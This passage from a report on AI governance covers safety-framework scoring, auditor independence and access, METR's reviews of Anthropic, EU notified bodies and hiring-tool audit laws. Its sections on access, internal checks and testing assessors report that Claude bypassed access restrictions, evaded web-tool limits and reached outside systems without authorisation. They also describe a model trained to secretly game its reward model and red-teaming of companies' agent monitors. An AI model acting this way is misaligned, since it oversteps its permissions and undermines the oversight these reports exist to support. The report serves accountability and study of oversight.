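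Prabhakar and colleagues compare the policies of seven countries and the EU but don't publish full scores for them. In their one example, which scores legal force, the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each receive a 5, and Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework would receive a 2. The rubric scores detail separately, because Singapore's guidance may describe a good practice more clearly than a broadly worded statute does.

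The other attempt, which has more results, is World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report whose leaders include researchers in Beijing and Cambridge. It assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators in six dimensions, using public evidence up to 31 August 2026. It gave each country a tier from S (the highest) to D on each indicator, and it counts the top two tiers, S and A, as "relatively stable arrangements". It publishes no national totals or rankings.

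| What the indicator covers | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Monitoring signs of risk | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Independent verification and compliance reviews | More than 40% |
| Red-teaming, system evaluation and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
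| Limiting risks through permissions and deployment controls | About a fifth |

The countries were generally better at writing standards than at checking or restricting systems. High-income countries did better overall, but the comparison between income groups is rough because 13 of the 24 countries were high-income and only three were in the lowest income group.

Each tier has conditions that a country must meet instead of weights, and these conditions can produce odd results. On laws and policies, a country with a comprehensive AI law in force but no recorded regulatory action on a specific AI product can get no higher than tier B. But a country whose government has only submitted an AI bill to the legislature can reach tier A if a regulator has held a single meeting about an AI product. Rewarding enforcement makes sense, but a country with only a bill and a meeting does not yet have a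 stable arrangement for regulating AI.

The two methods also treat missing evidence differently. The World Internet Conference records a "no" when its researchers find nothing in the listed sources, while acknowledging that the arrangement may still exist. Prabhakar and colleagues give a score of 1 only when the search supports a finding of absence. If the grader can't tell, perhaps because the guidance is unavailable in a language the team reads, the item is marked "not scorable" and left out of the average. Suppose a country scores 4, 4 and 2 on three items and the grader can't find evidence on a fourth. Scoring the fourth as a 1 gives an average of 2.75, and leaving it out gives 3.33. Leaving it out is fairer to countries that publish little, but it could reward secrecy, so Prabhakar and colleagues require graders to report how much of the rubric they could score.

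### Weights and graders

A ranking can depend on the weights as much as on the documents. Suppose one company scores 60 for governance and 20 for risk analysis, and a second scores 30 and 45. With equal weights, the first company wins by 40 to 37.5. If governance counts for 30% and risk analysis for 70%, the second wins by 40.5 to 32:

0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 20 = 32

0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 45 = 40.5

The top scorer changes when the weight on governance falls below about 45%. Both weightings are defensible, since people who think good decisions depend mainly on who makes them will weight governance heavily, while those who think a board can't manage a risk nobody has measured will give it less weight.

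SaferAI weighted its four dimensions equally, and some of its rankings are just as fragile. If governance counted for less than about 19% instead of 25%, with the rest split evenly between the other three dimensions, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic. Without governance, G42 would fall from third to fifth. Other results hold under any weighting. OpenAI outscored nine of the other eleven companies in all four dimensions, so none of those nine could overtake it. No company could exceed 49%, because a weighted average can't be higher than its highest component. The finding that all the frameworks fall far short of SaferAI's criteria depends much less on the weights than the order of the top two does.

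The graders' judgement adds more uncertainty, because the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) isn't sharp. If all 65 criteria counted equally, moving one score from 25% to 50% would raise a company's total by about 0.4 points. Three such changes would be enough to reverse Anthropic's one-point lead.

At SaferAI, one researcher initially scored three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This probably made the scores more consistent, but the team can't tell from them how often two people would have reached the same score independently. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend that graders work separately, calculate their agreement before they discuss anything, and keep the original scores. They suggest a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which treats a disagreement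 between 4 and 5 as less serious than one between 1 and 5.

### Written commitments and actual practice

Even perfect agreement between graders would establish only what the documents contain. SaferAI took the frameworks at face value, so its scores can misrepresent a company's conduct, underrating one with careful staff and a vague policy and overrating one that makes strong promises and ignores them. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Its draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattack capabilities, and the final framework, published that August, no longer contained them.

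A high score doesn't show that a promise is good, either. Under SaferAI's criteria, a company would earn credit for defining a clear threshold even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model would never reach it. It would also earn credit for committing to an outside audit even if it hired an auditor with little expertise.

SaferAI defends grading the text anyway because it thinks companies should publish those practices. That is reasonable for public accountability, since outsiders can't rely on safeguards that a company leaves out of its framework, and the company can drop them without anyone noticing. But only people with access to the company's records can find out what it actually does.

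### The case for discretion

Companies have a serious argument for vague wording. They are writing rules for models that don't exist yet, using tests that may turn out to be poor. Suppose a company promises to stop development when a model scores 60% on a set of hacking tasks, and later discovers that the answers were in the training data. It must then either stop for no good reason or break its promise. Defenders of flexible frameworks also argue that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. For example, researchers who know that a certain score will stop the project have a reason to find fault with the test.

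SaferAI accepts that discretion may suit a framework that mainly helps a company learn how to manage risk. It concludes that the frameworks it graded are better suited to this purpose than to public accountability. The discretion becomes a problem once laws rely on these frameworks, because an authority can't enforce wording like "as appropriate".

Companies could keep some discretion over the decision and still commit to rules for how they make it. A framework could name the person who decides, set a 30-day deadline for deciding after a worrying test result, and require the company to publish its reasons. The company in the hacking example could then explain that the test was faulty and carry on, and outsiders could judge the explanation. SaferAI's rubric partly allows for this, since a company can earn credit on some criteria through outside verification instead of a firm public commitment.

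Discretion is harder to defend when it depends on competitors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. Several of the frameworks SaferAI graded allowed for this. Anthropic said in its 2025 policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If every company has such a clause, the least careful company can lower the standard for all of them.

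OpenAI's 2025 framework had a similar clause with stricter conditions. Before lowering its safeguards, the company had to confirm rigorously that a rival had developed or released such a system, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to show that they were stronger. Anyone can check whether the announcement appeared, but an outsider would need to see the company's evidence to check its judgement about risk.

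## Can assessors find and report what is wrong?

A framework shows what a company has promised, but an assessor has to look inside the company to learn what it does. To find and report faults, the assessor needs independence, access, competence and time.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how outsiders were assessing the most capable AI systems as of December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Most assessments were one-off, and evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

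### Independence

An auditor that earns most of its income from a few clients has a reason not to upset them. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors approved fraudulent accounts, as warnings. The same incentive exists wherever the audited company picks and pays its auditor, as employers do under New York City's law on bias audits.

Letting the company choose its auditor can produce misleading results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a biased hiring tool has a 30% chance of passing any one auditor's review. If the auditors' verdicts are independent, a company that hires four in turn has a 76% chance of getting at least one favourable report (1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76). If it can keep the other reports secret, the public sees only favourable ones.

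The right to publish therefore matters as much as the source of the money. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has worked for Anthropic under several sets of terms. It was not paid for evaluating the model Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and the agreement let Anthropic review and edit the summary (METR, 2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, discloses that Anthropic could veto or redact it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. By November, METR had obtained the right to tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether the redaction mattered.

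METR also published criticism in May 2026, finding that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the section relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions (METR, 2026).

An assessor that refuses payment can still have ties to the companies it assesses. METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and free tokens, the units in which they meter use of their models. For its largest project at Anthropic, it also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

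Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve when the evaluator needs the company's permission to do its work. Readers usually can't tell from a single report whether this dependence put pressure on the evaluator, so the terms of the engagement are worth reading before the findings.

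### Access

Different kinds of evidence support different conclusions.

| Evidence | What it lets an assessor conclude | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs | A fault exists, if a test triggers it | The assessor has only the developer's account of how the model behaves |
| Model internals and training data | Why the model behaves as it does | A fault that none of the test questions triggers stays hidden |
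| Company records | Whether the company ran its tests as described, on the model it actually uses | The assessor examines a safe system and misses a riskier one |
| Staff interviews | How people made decisions and which documents deserve trust | The assessor doesn't know what to ask for |

A 2025 experiment at Anthropic shows how much access can matter. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim, which was to get high scores from the software that rated its answers during training. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had access to its internals and training data, and all three identified the aim. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed. Four teams are too few to measure the benefit of access, but the result is what one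 would expect if some faults rarely appear in ordinary answers.

Company records help assessors avoid what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an assessor is right about one component but wrong about the company. A developer may have a well-controlled public chatbot and a more capable internal model with wider permissions. An assessor who saw only the chatbot could write an accurate report that gives a false impression of the company's overall risk. The same can happen if the developer changes a filter or adds a tool after the assessment.

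The AI Act gives notified bodies fairly strong rights on paper. Annex VII lets them see the data that a provider used to train and test its system, and run their own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. They can also examine the trained model, but only after other reasonable means of checking have failed.

### Competence and time

Somebody assessing the Rotterdam company's CV-ranking tool would need to understand machine learning, statistics, recruitment and discrimination law. An auditor without that knowledge can confirm that a test report exists but not that the test was any good, so their audit tends to list documents and contain few technical questions.

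ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 17021-1 prohibits a certification body from also selling its client advice on the management system, and it requires annual surveillance audits and recertification every three years. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for auditors' knowledge of AI and for calculating how long an audit should take. Following it should make ISO/IEC 42001 certificates more dependable, though they still won't cover the accuracy or fairness of any product.

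An assessor with too little time has to rely on the company's own information. METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1. It ran a few tests itself but worked mainly from material Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. METR called the result preliminary. Jurkovic and colleagues likewise described their review as relatively lightweight, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Reviewers who work this way can find weak arguments and contradictions, but they can't find a problem that the company left out of the material.

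### AVERI's assurance levels

Brundage leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits of AI developers. He and his colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the audit can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off, and limited internal information | Conclusions about that system, relying heavily on the company's statements |
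| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to internals, records of computing use, internal documents and staff in several departments | Broader conclusions about the company, with some of its tests repeated |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, and authority to examine any area of concern | Much greater confidence that the audit would catch subtle errors |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full view of systems, hardware and governance | Assurance that the company is not deceiving the auditor in any important way |

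Audits at the first two levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, can catch mistakes but are unlikely to catch deliberate fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they considered the upper two levels technically and organisationally infeasible.

They count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. METR read unredacted drafts of the report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes.

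Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, and would probably gain from more demand for audits. That is a reason to examine the recommendations carefully, but even someone who rejects the recommendations can use the levels, which make it harder for a company to present two weeks of testing as a full audit.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

In its most ambitious assessment so far, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. If each model helps to build its successor, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than safeguards. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews, Bot Mutiny reports.

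METR says the data it received included measures from several stages of training, computing use, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model, as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

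Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and were confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

The conclusion is stronger than the public evidence supports. Scores on Anthropic's composite of many benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also relied on evidence that it couldn't publish.

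METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this confidential information because it could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

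Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would interest its competitors, and faster competitors could increase the danger that METR was studying. But the policy also protects the company commercially, and outsiders can't tell how much of the material was dangerous to release. A regulator or second assessor with access to the full evidence could check METR's reasoning without publishing that evidence. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain the full report.

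Halfway through the investigation, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. AVERI expects assessors to have access to records of computing use at AAL-2, so the investigation fell short of that level in at least one respect, despite its length and the number of interviews.

#### The August risk report

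METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and said a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

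The public wording was equally consistent with a figure of 1.3 or 1.97, so only readers of the private version could have known how close the company thought it was.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who was not on the team, read the November assessment and went further, writing that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

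### What Anthropic's own checks missed

A company's employees usually have better access than any outsider, but they can still take months to find a failure. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour that nobody had asked for. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency involved and judged the real-world impact minimal.

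Anthropic considered these actions much less severe than several incidents during hacking tests, one of which went unnoticed for more than six months. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

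The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic could therefore find the fourth incident once it searched the right records, and it searched them because an outside assessor was going to see them. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes another problem that was slow to be discovered, an eleven-month gap in a safeguard against help with chemical and biological weapons.

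Anthropic published these failures itself, and a company that looked less hard would have had fewer to report. The number of disclosed incidents is therefore a poor way to compare developers. The time between an incident and its discovery is a better measure of how well the checks work, although it also covers only the incidents that someone found.

Under the EU's code of practice, developers must assign responsibility for internal risk assurance and provide the people, money, information and computing power it needs (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). Outsiders have to find out whether this arrangement works. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed in response.

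### Who checks high-risk systems in Europe

Most providers of high-risk AI in the EU will depend on internal checks alone before they sell a system. The AI Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. In seven of them, providers assess themselves:

- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
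- justice and democratic processes

The eighth is biometrics, where providers need a notified body if they haven't fully applied harmonised standards or their official substitute. Some products that contain AI, such as medical devices, also need one.

Smuha (2025) argues in *The European Union's AI Act* that the Act delegates regulation to the companies it is supposed to regulate, without adequate oversight or means of redress. Providers can even judge for themselves whether a system in one of the Act's listed areas is risky enough for the requirements to apply. Smuha traces the problem to the Act's origins in product safety law, which treats AI much like a toy or a measuring instrument, although AI is often part of a larger social system. An open letter that Uuk summarises makes a similar complaint about the most capable general-purpose models. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity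 to verify what developers declare about computing use and test results.

Defenders of self-assessment reply that outside assessment costs money. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that verifying an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, might cost the supplier €3,000 to €7,500. That is about 2% to 4% of the price, which seems bearable for many companies but would hurt a small one that updates its product often. A thorough technical audit could cost far more than the Commission assumed.

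Capacity is a stronger objection. Suppose five notified bodies each have eight qualified assessors who work 200 days a year, and each assessment takes 40 days. Together they can assess 200 systems a year. They would need 18 months for 300 biometric systems, and 25 years for 5,000 high-risk systems of all kinds. Rushing the assessments would shorten the queue, but assessors would lose time they need to find problems.

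The Act's recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, justify limiting outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" mainly on the grounds that existing certifiers know product safety and the risks of AI are different. This is a reasonable argument for introducing outside assessment gradually, but a poor one for permanent self-assessment, because certifiers are unlikely to gain experience with hiring or credit systems they never assess.

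#### The supply of notified bodies

The Act's rules for designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025. Organisations can apply for designation under the Act itself, and bodies that already certify products such as medical devices can also serve if they show that they have the necessary AI expertise. The Commission lists designated bodies in a public database called NANDO, but the database does not show how many AI specialists they employ or how long a provider would have to wait for an assessment.

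The EU has already run short of assessors for medical devices. Stricter rules adopted in 2017 required all notified bodies, the organizations that assess these devices, to apply for a new designation. Too few had been designated by the time manufacturers needed them, so in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many existing devices to 2027 or 2028. The same bodies may now also have to assess the AI in those devices.

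If the harmonised standards for biometric systems are late, more providers will need a notified body to assess their systems, while the first of these bodies are still learning how to do it.

### How a notified body missed a fraud

An outside assessor can miss a serious fault. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants that hundreds of thousands of women received. The notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. A French court later convicted PIP's founder of fraud.

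TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to the EU's Court of Justice, which considered a German patient's claim in 2017. It announced every visit in advance and never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. The patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't buying enough of the approved gel to fill its implants.

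The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. The body had to act only if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the requirements. But an auditor who looks only where the manufacturer expects is unlikely to find such evidence. The EU's later medical device rules require notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

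An AI company could commit a similar fraud by submitting one model for assessment and selling another. The documents and test results would be genuine, but they would not describe the product customers used. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors at AAL-2 compare statistical "signatures" of the two models, which is roughly like taking an implant off the shelf and testing the gel. The Rotterdam company's auditor could more simply buy access to the CV-ranking tool under another name and rerun the accuracy test.

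### Testing the assessors

The PIP fraud continued for years partly because nobody tested how well the checks worked. One way to do that is to have a second assessor repeat the work without seeing the first one's findings. The overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose one assessor finds 20 faults in a system, another finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second assessor found half of the first one's faults. If the second also found half of all the faults, the system has about 30. Together they found 25, which leaves about five undiscovered. If both used the same tests, they would tend to find the same faults and the estimate would be too low.

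Researchers have tried partial versions of this for AI. Brundage and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) re-examines tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. In nine of the institute's 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic published its analysis alongside an independent report on the incident. Having two accounts is useful, especially because Anthropic had built the model and the institute had deliberately left the model's internet access on. But analysing existing transcripts can test only how an incident was interpreted, not whether new tests would have uncovered other faults.

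Planting known defects measures detection more directly. Suppose an organiser hides 20 faults in copies of a system and an auditor finds 14. The auditor's detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 85%, so distinguishing a good auditor from an average one would take many more faults. The planted faults also have to resemble real ones, because an auditor who finds crude sabotage may still miss a subtle bias in the training data.

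The experiment with the hidden objective was a test of this kind. METR has also tried to get past the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own AI agents, which tests a company's internal checks rather than an outside auditor. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system during a three-week exercise. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified this.

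Organisers can also give several auditors the same system, evidence and deadline, then compare their verdicts. Testing laboratories routinely take part in such comparisons. An organiser sends them identical samples, and a laboratory whose measurements differ sharply from the others has to find out why. This is harder to arrange in AI because developers negotiate a separate, confidential contract with each evaluator, so two evaluators rarely see the same evidence. The hidden-objective experiment came close to such a comparison, but it deliberately gave one team less access than the others.

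Agreement between auditors is not enough to show that they are right, since eight more announced visits to PIP by other notified bodies might have produced eight more clean reports. A comparison is more useful if the organiser has planted some of the faults and knows the right answer. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that inspects accounting firms, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could run these comparisons regularly and publish the results, so that if a company chose the most lenient auditor, others could at least see that it had.

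## Do required audits and adopted standards reduce harm?

There is no good evidence yet that any AI standard or compulsory AI audit has reduced harm, mainly because hardly anyone has tried to measure it. Even when an employer fixes a biased hiring tool after an audit, an evaluator has to work out whether the employer would have fixed it without the audit.

In *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (2025), Lane wrote that most standards bodies don't track the impact of their standards after finishing them.

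### Lane's theory of change

In her 2026 report for NIST, Lane proposes evaluating AI standards much as economists evaluate anti-poverty programmes. The evaluator starts with a theory of change, an explicit account of how work on a standard should lead to its intended results. The table sets out the theory's five stages, with an example adapted from one of Lane's.

| Stage | For an AI standard | Example: linking benefit records |
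|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Experts' time, existing research, comments from users | Statisticians and benefits staff join a committee |
| Activities | Drafting, consultation and voting | The committee agrees how to measure errors in linked records |
| Outputs | The published document | A standard on data quality |
| Outcomes | Adoption, and changes in what adopters do | Agencies use the standard and make fewer errors |
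| Goals | Faster innovation, lower costs, trustworthy AI | Fewer people wrongly lose their benefits |

In the example, agencies use AI to decide which benefit and earnings records belong to the same person, and a wrong match can cost somebody money. Suppose the standard is published and the number of wrongful refusals doesn't fall. The evaluator can use the theory of change to decide where to look for the reason. Perhaps few agencies adopted the standard, or they adopted it and made just as many errors, or the errors fell but most refusals had another cause.

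A standards body controls only the first three stages, so counting its meetings and publications doesn't measure its impact. Lane treats adoption as the main outcome to watch at first, and suggests tracking it through purchases, downloads, citations and surveys. These are weak signals, since a company can download a standard and ignore it. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, Lane adds that standards without a clear use are less likely to be adopted.

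Evaluators then need to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the standard. They do this with a comparison group, such as similar companies that didn't adopt the standard. To learn which of two standards works better, they can instead compare companies that follow one with companies that follow the other. Lane recommends collecting data before the standard takes effect, because an evaluator who starts afterwards may have no reliable baseline.

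Lane acknowledges that nobody has applied her approach to AI standards "or to standards more generally". This understates earlier work on standards in general, because economists have used comparison groups to study older ones such as ISO 9001. She is also too optimistic when she writes that standards developed with the people who will use them "inevitably" increase innovation and trust. An evaluation should test whether they do, and she herself mentions that governments can use technical standards to keep competitors out of a market.

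### A difference-in-differences example

Suppose some companies adopt a new standard for testing their AI tools. They averaged 10 incidents each in the year before adoption and 6 in the year after. The standard may not have caused the whole drop, because companies that didn't adopt it also improved, from an average of 9 incidents to 7. Perhaps all the companies were buying better models.

| | Before | After | Change |
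|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Other companies | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| Estimated effect of the standard | | | −2 |

The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the other companies' change from the adopters' change: (6 − 10) − (7 − 9) = −2. The standard therefore appears to have prevented two incidents per company, not four.

This estimate depends on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the standard, the adopters' average would have changed by the same amount as the other companies' average. Nobody can test that directly, but an evaluator can check whether the two averages changed by the same amount in earlier years. If the adopters' average had fallen from 12 incidents to 10 in the previous year while the others' stayed at 9, the adopters were already improving by two incidents a year more than the others, and the standard may have had no effect.

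Chance matters too. If incidents happen independently at a steady rate, the standard error of the estimate is

√((10 + 6 + 9 + 7) / *n*),

where *n* is the number of companies in each group. With one company in each, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 fewer incidents to 9 more. It takes 31 companies in each group before an estimate of two fewer incidents excludes zero, and real companies vary more than this formula assumes. Only twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks after promising to at Seoul, so the method is unlikely to reveal whether a standard for frontier developers works unless its effect is very large.

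### Why the comparison can mislead

Companies choose whether to adopt a voluntary standard, and Lane warns that those that do may differ systematically from those that don't. Difference-in-differences controls for differences that stay constant, such as adopters having always had more careful engineers. But if a new chief executive adopts the standard and doubles the testing budget in the same month, the method can't separate the effects of the two changes.

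One remedy is to randomise the encouragement to adopt. Suppose a regulator offers free help with the standard to a random half of 200 companies. If 60% of the companies with the offer adopt the standard and 20% of the rest do, the offer raised adoption by 40 percentage points. If the companies with the offer have 0.8 fewer incidents on average, the standard prevented an average of about two incidents (0.8 / 0.4) in each company that adopted it because of the offer. For this to work, the offer must affect incidents only through adoption, so the free help mustn't include general safety advice. Lane notes that randomised trials can be extremely expensive, while evaluations that use existing data can be quite cheap. A cheaper option is to use a cutoff. If a law required audits only from employers with at least 100 staff, an evaluator could compare employers just above that size with those just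 below it.

A company may also adopt several standards at once. If every company that adopts a standard on bias also adopts one on data quality, no statistical method can separate their effects. This will be a serious problem in Europe, where providers of high-risk systems may start using half a dozen harmonised standards around the time the AI Act's requirements begin to apply. A fall in harm could then come from any of the standards or from the law. An evaluator could still compare providers that follow the standards with those that comply in other ways, but that would measure only how much the standards reduce harm beyond what the law already achieves.

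Lane's third concern is outcome measures that don't match what the evaluator cares about. If a survey found that people trusted hiring tools more after certification, the certificates would look successful even if the tools were as biased as before. Complaints are also a poor measure, because rejected applicants rarely learn why a tool ranked them low. For that reason alone, the Rotterdam company could receive two complaints a year both before and after adopting a standard.

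Finally, a result may not carry over elsewhere. A standard that reduces errors in a large hospital with its own data team might do nothing for a small clinic. Lane accepts that some evaluations won't be possible because there are too few cases or too many things changing at once. She thinks a theory of change is still worth having, since it can show under what conditions a standard worked.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

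The best-documented attempt to reduce harm through compulsory AI audits is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions in the city unless the tool has had a bias audit and they give candidates the required notices. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". Employers must renew the audit every year and post a summary of the results on their websites.

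The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor calculates it for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If a tool selects 30% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, and white applicants are the most selected group, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 30/50, or 0.6. For a tool that scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

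American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 can post the result and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although the employer may be breaking others.

The law is meant to work through publicity. Job applicants would read the audits and avoid employers with biased tools, employers would demand better tools, and vendors would improve their products.

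#### How many employers posted an audit

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits as a job applicant might. In late 2023, the students checked the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found that 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) had posted a notice telling applicants about the tool. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

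The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool isn't covered. The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. DCWP says this includes, for example, giving the tool's score more weight than any other criterion. Two employers could therefore use the same product and only one would need an audit. Outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

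The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also couldn't see notices that employers sent only to people who had applied. Both limits affect the exact percentages but probably don't explain why audits were so scarce.

Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, which could be less than the cost of a discrimination lawsuit in which the audit served as evidence. Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, but employers with worse results may not have published them. Several auditors told researchers in a related study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

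#### What the audits measured

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is a much higher rate than Wright and colleagues' nine ratios out of 386, partly because it counts audits with any low ratio rather than individual ratios. Wright and colleagues had 13 distinct reports with about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and the low ones occur at random, about half of all reports with 30 ratios will contain at least one (1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50).

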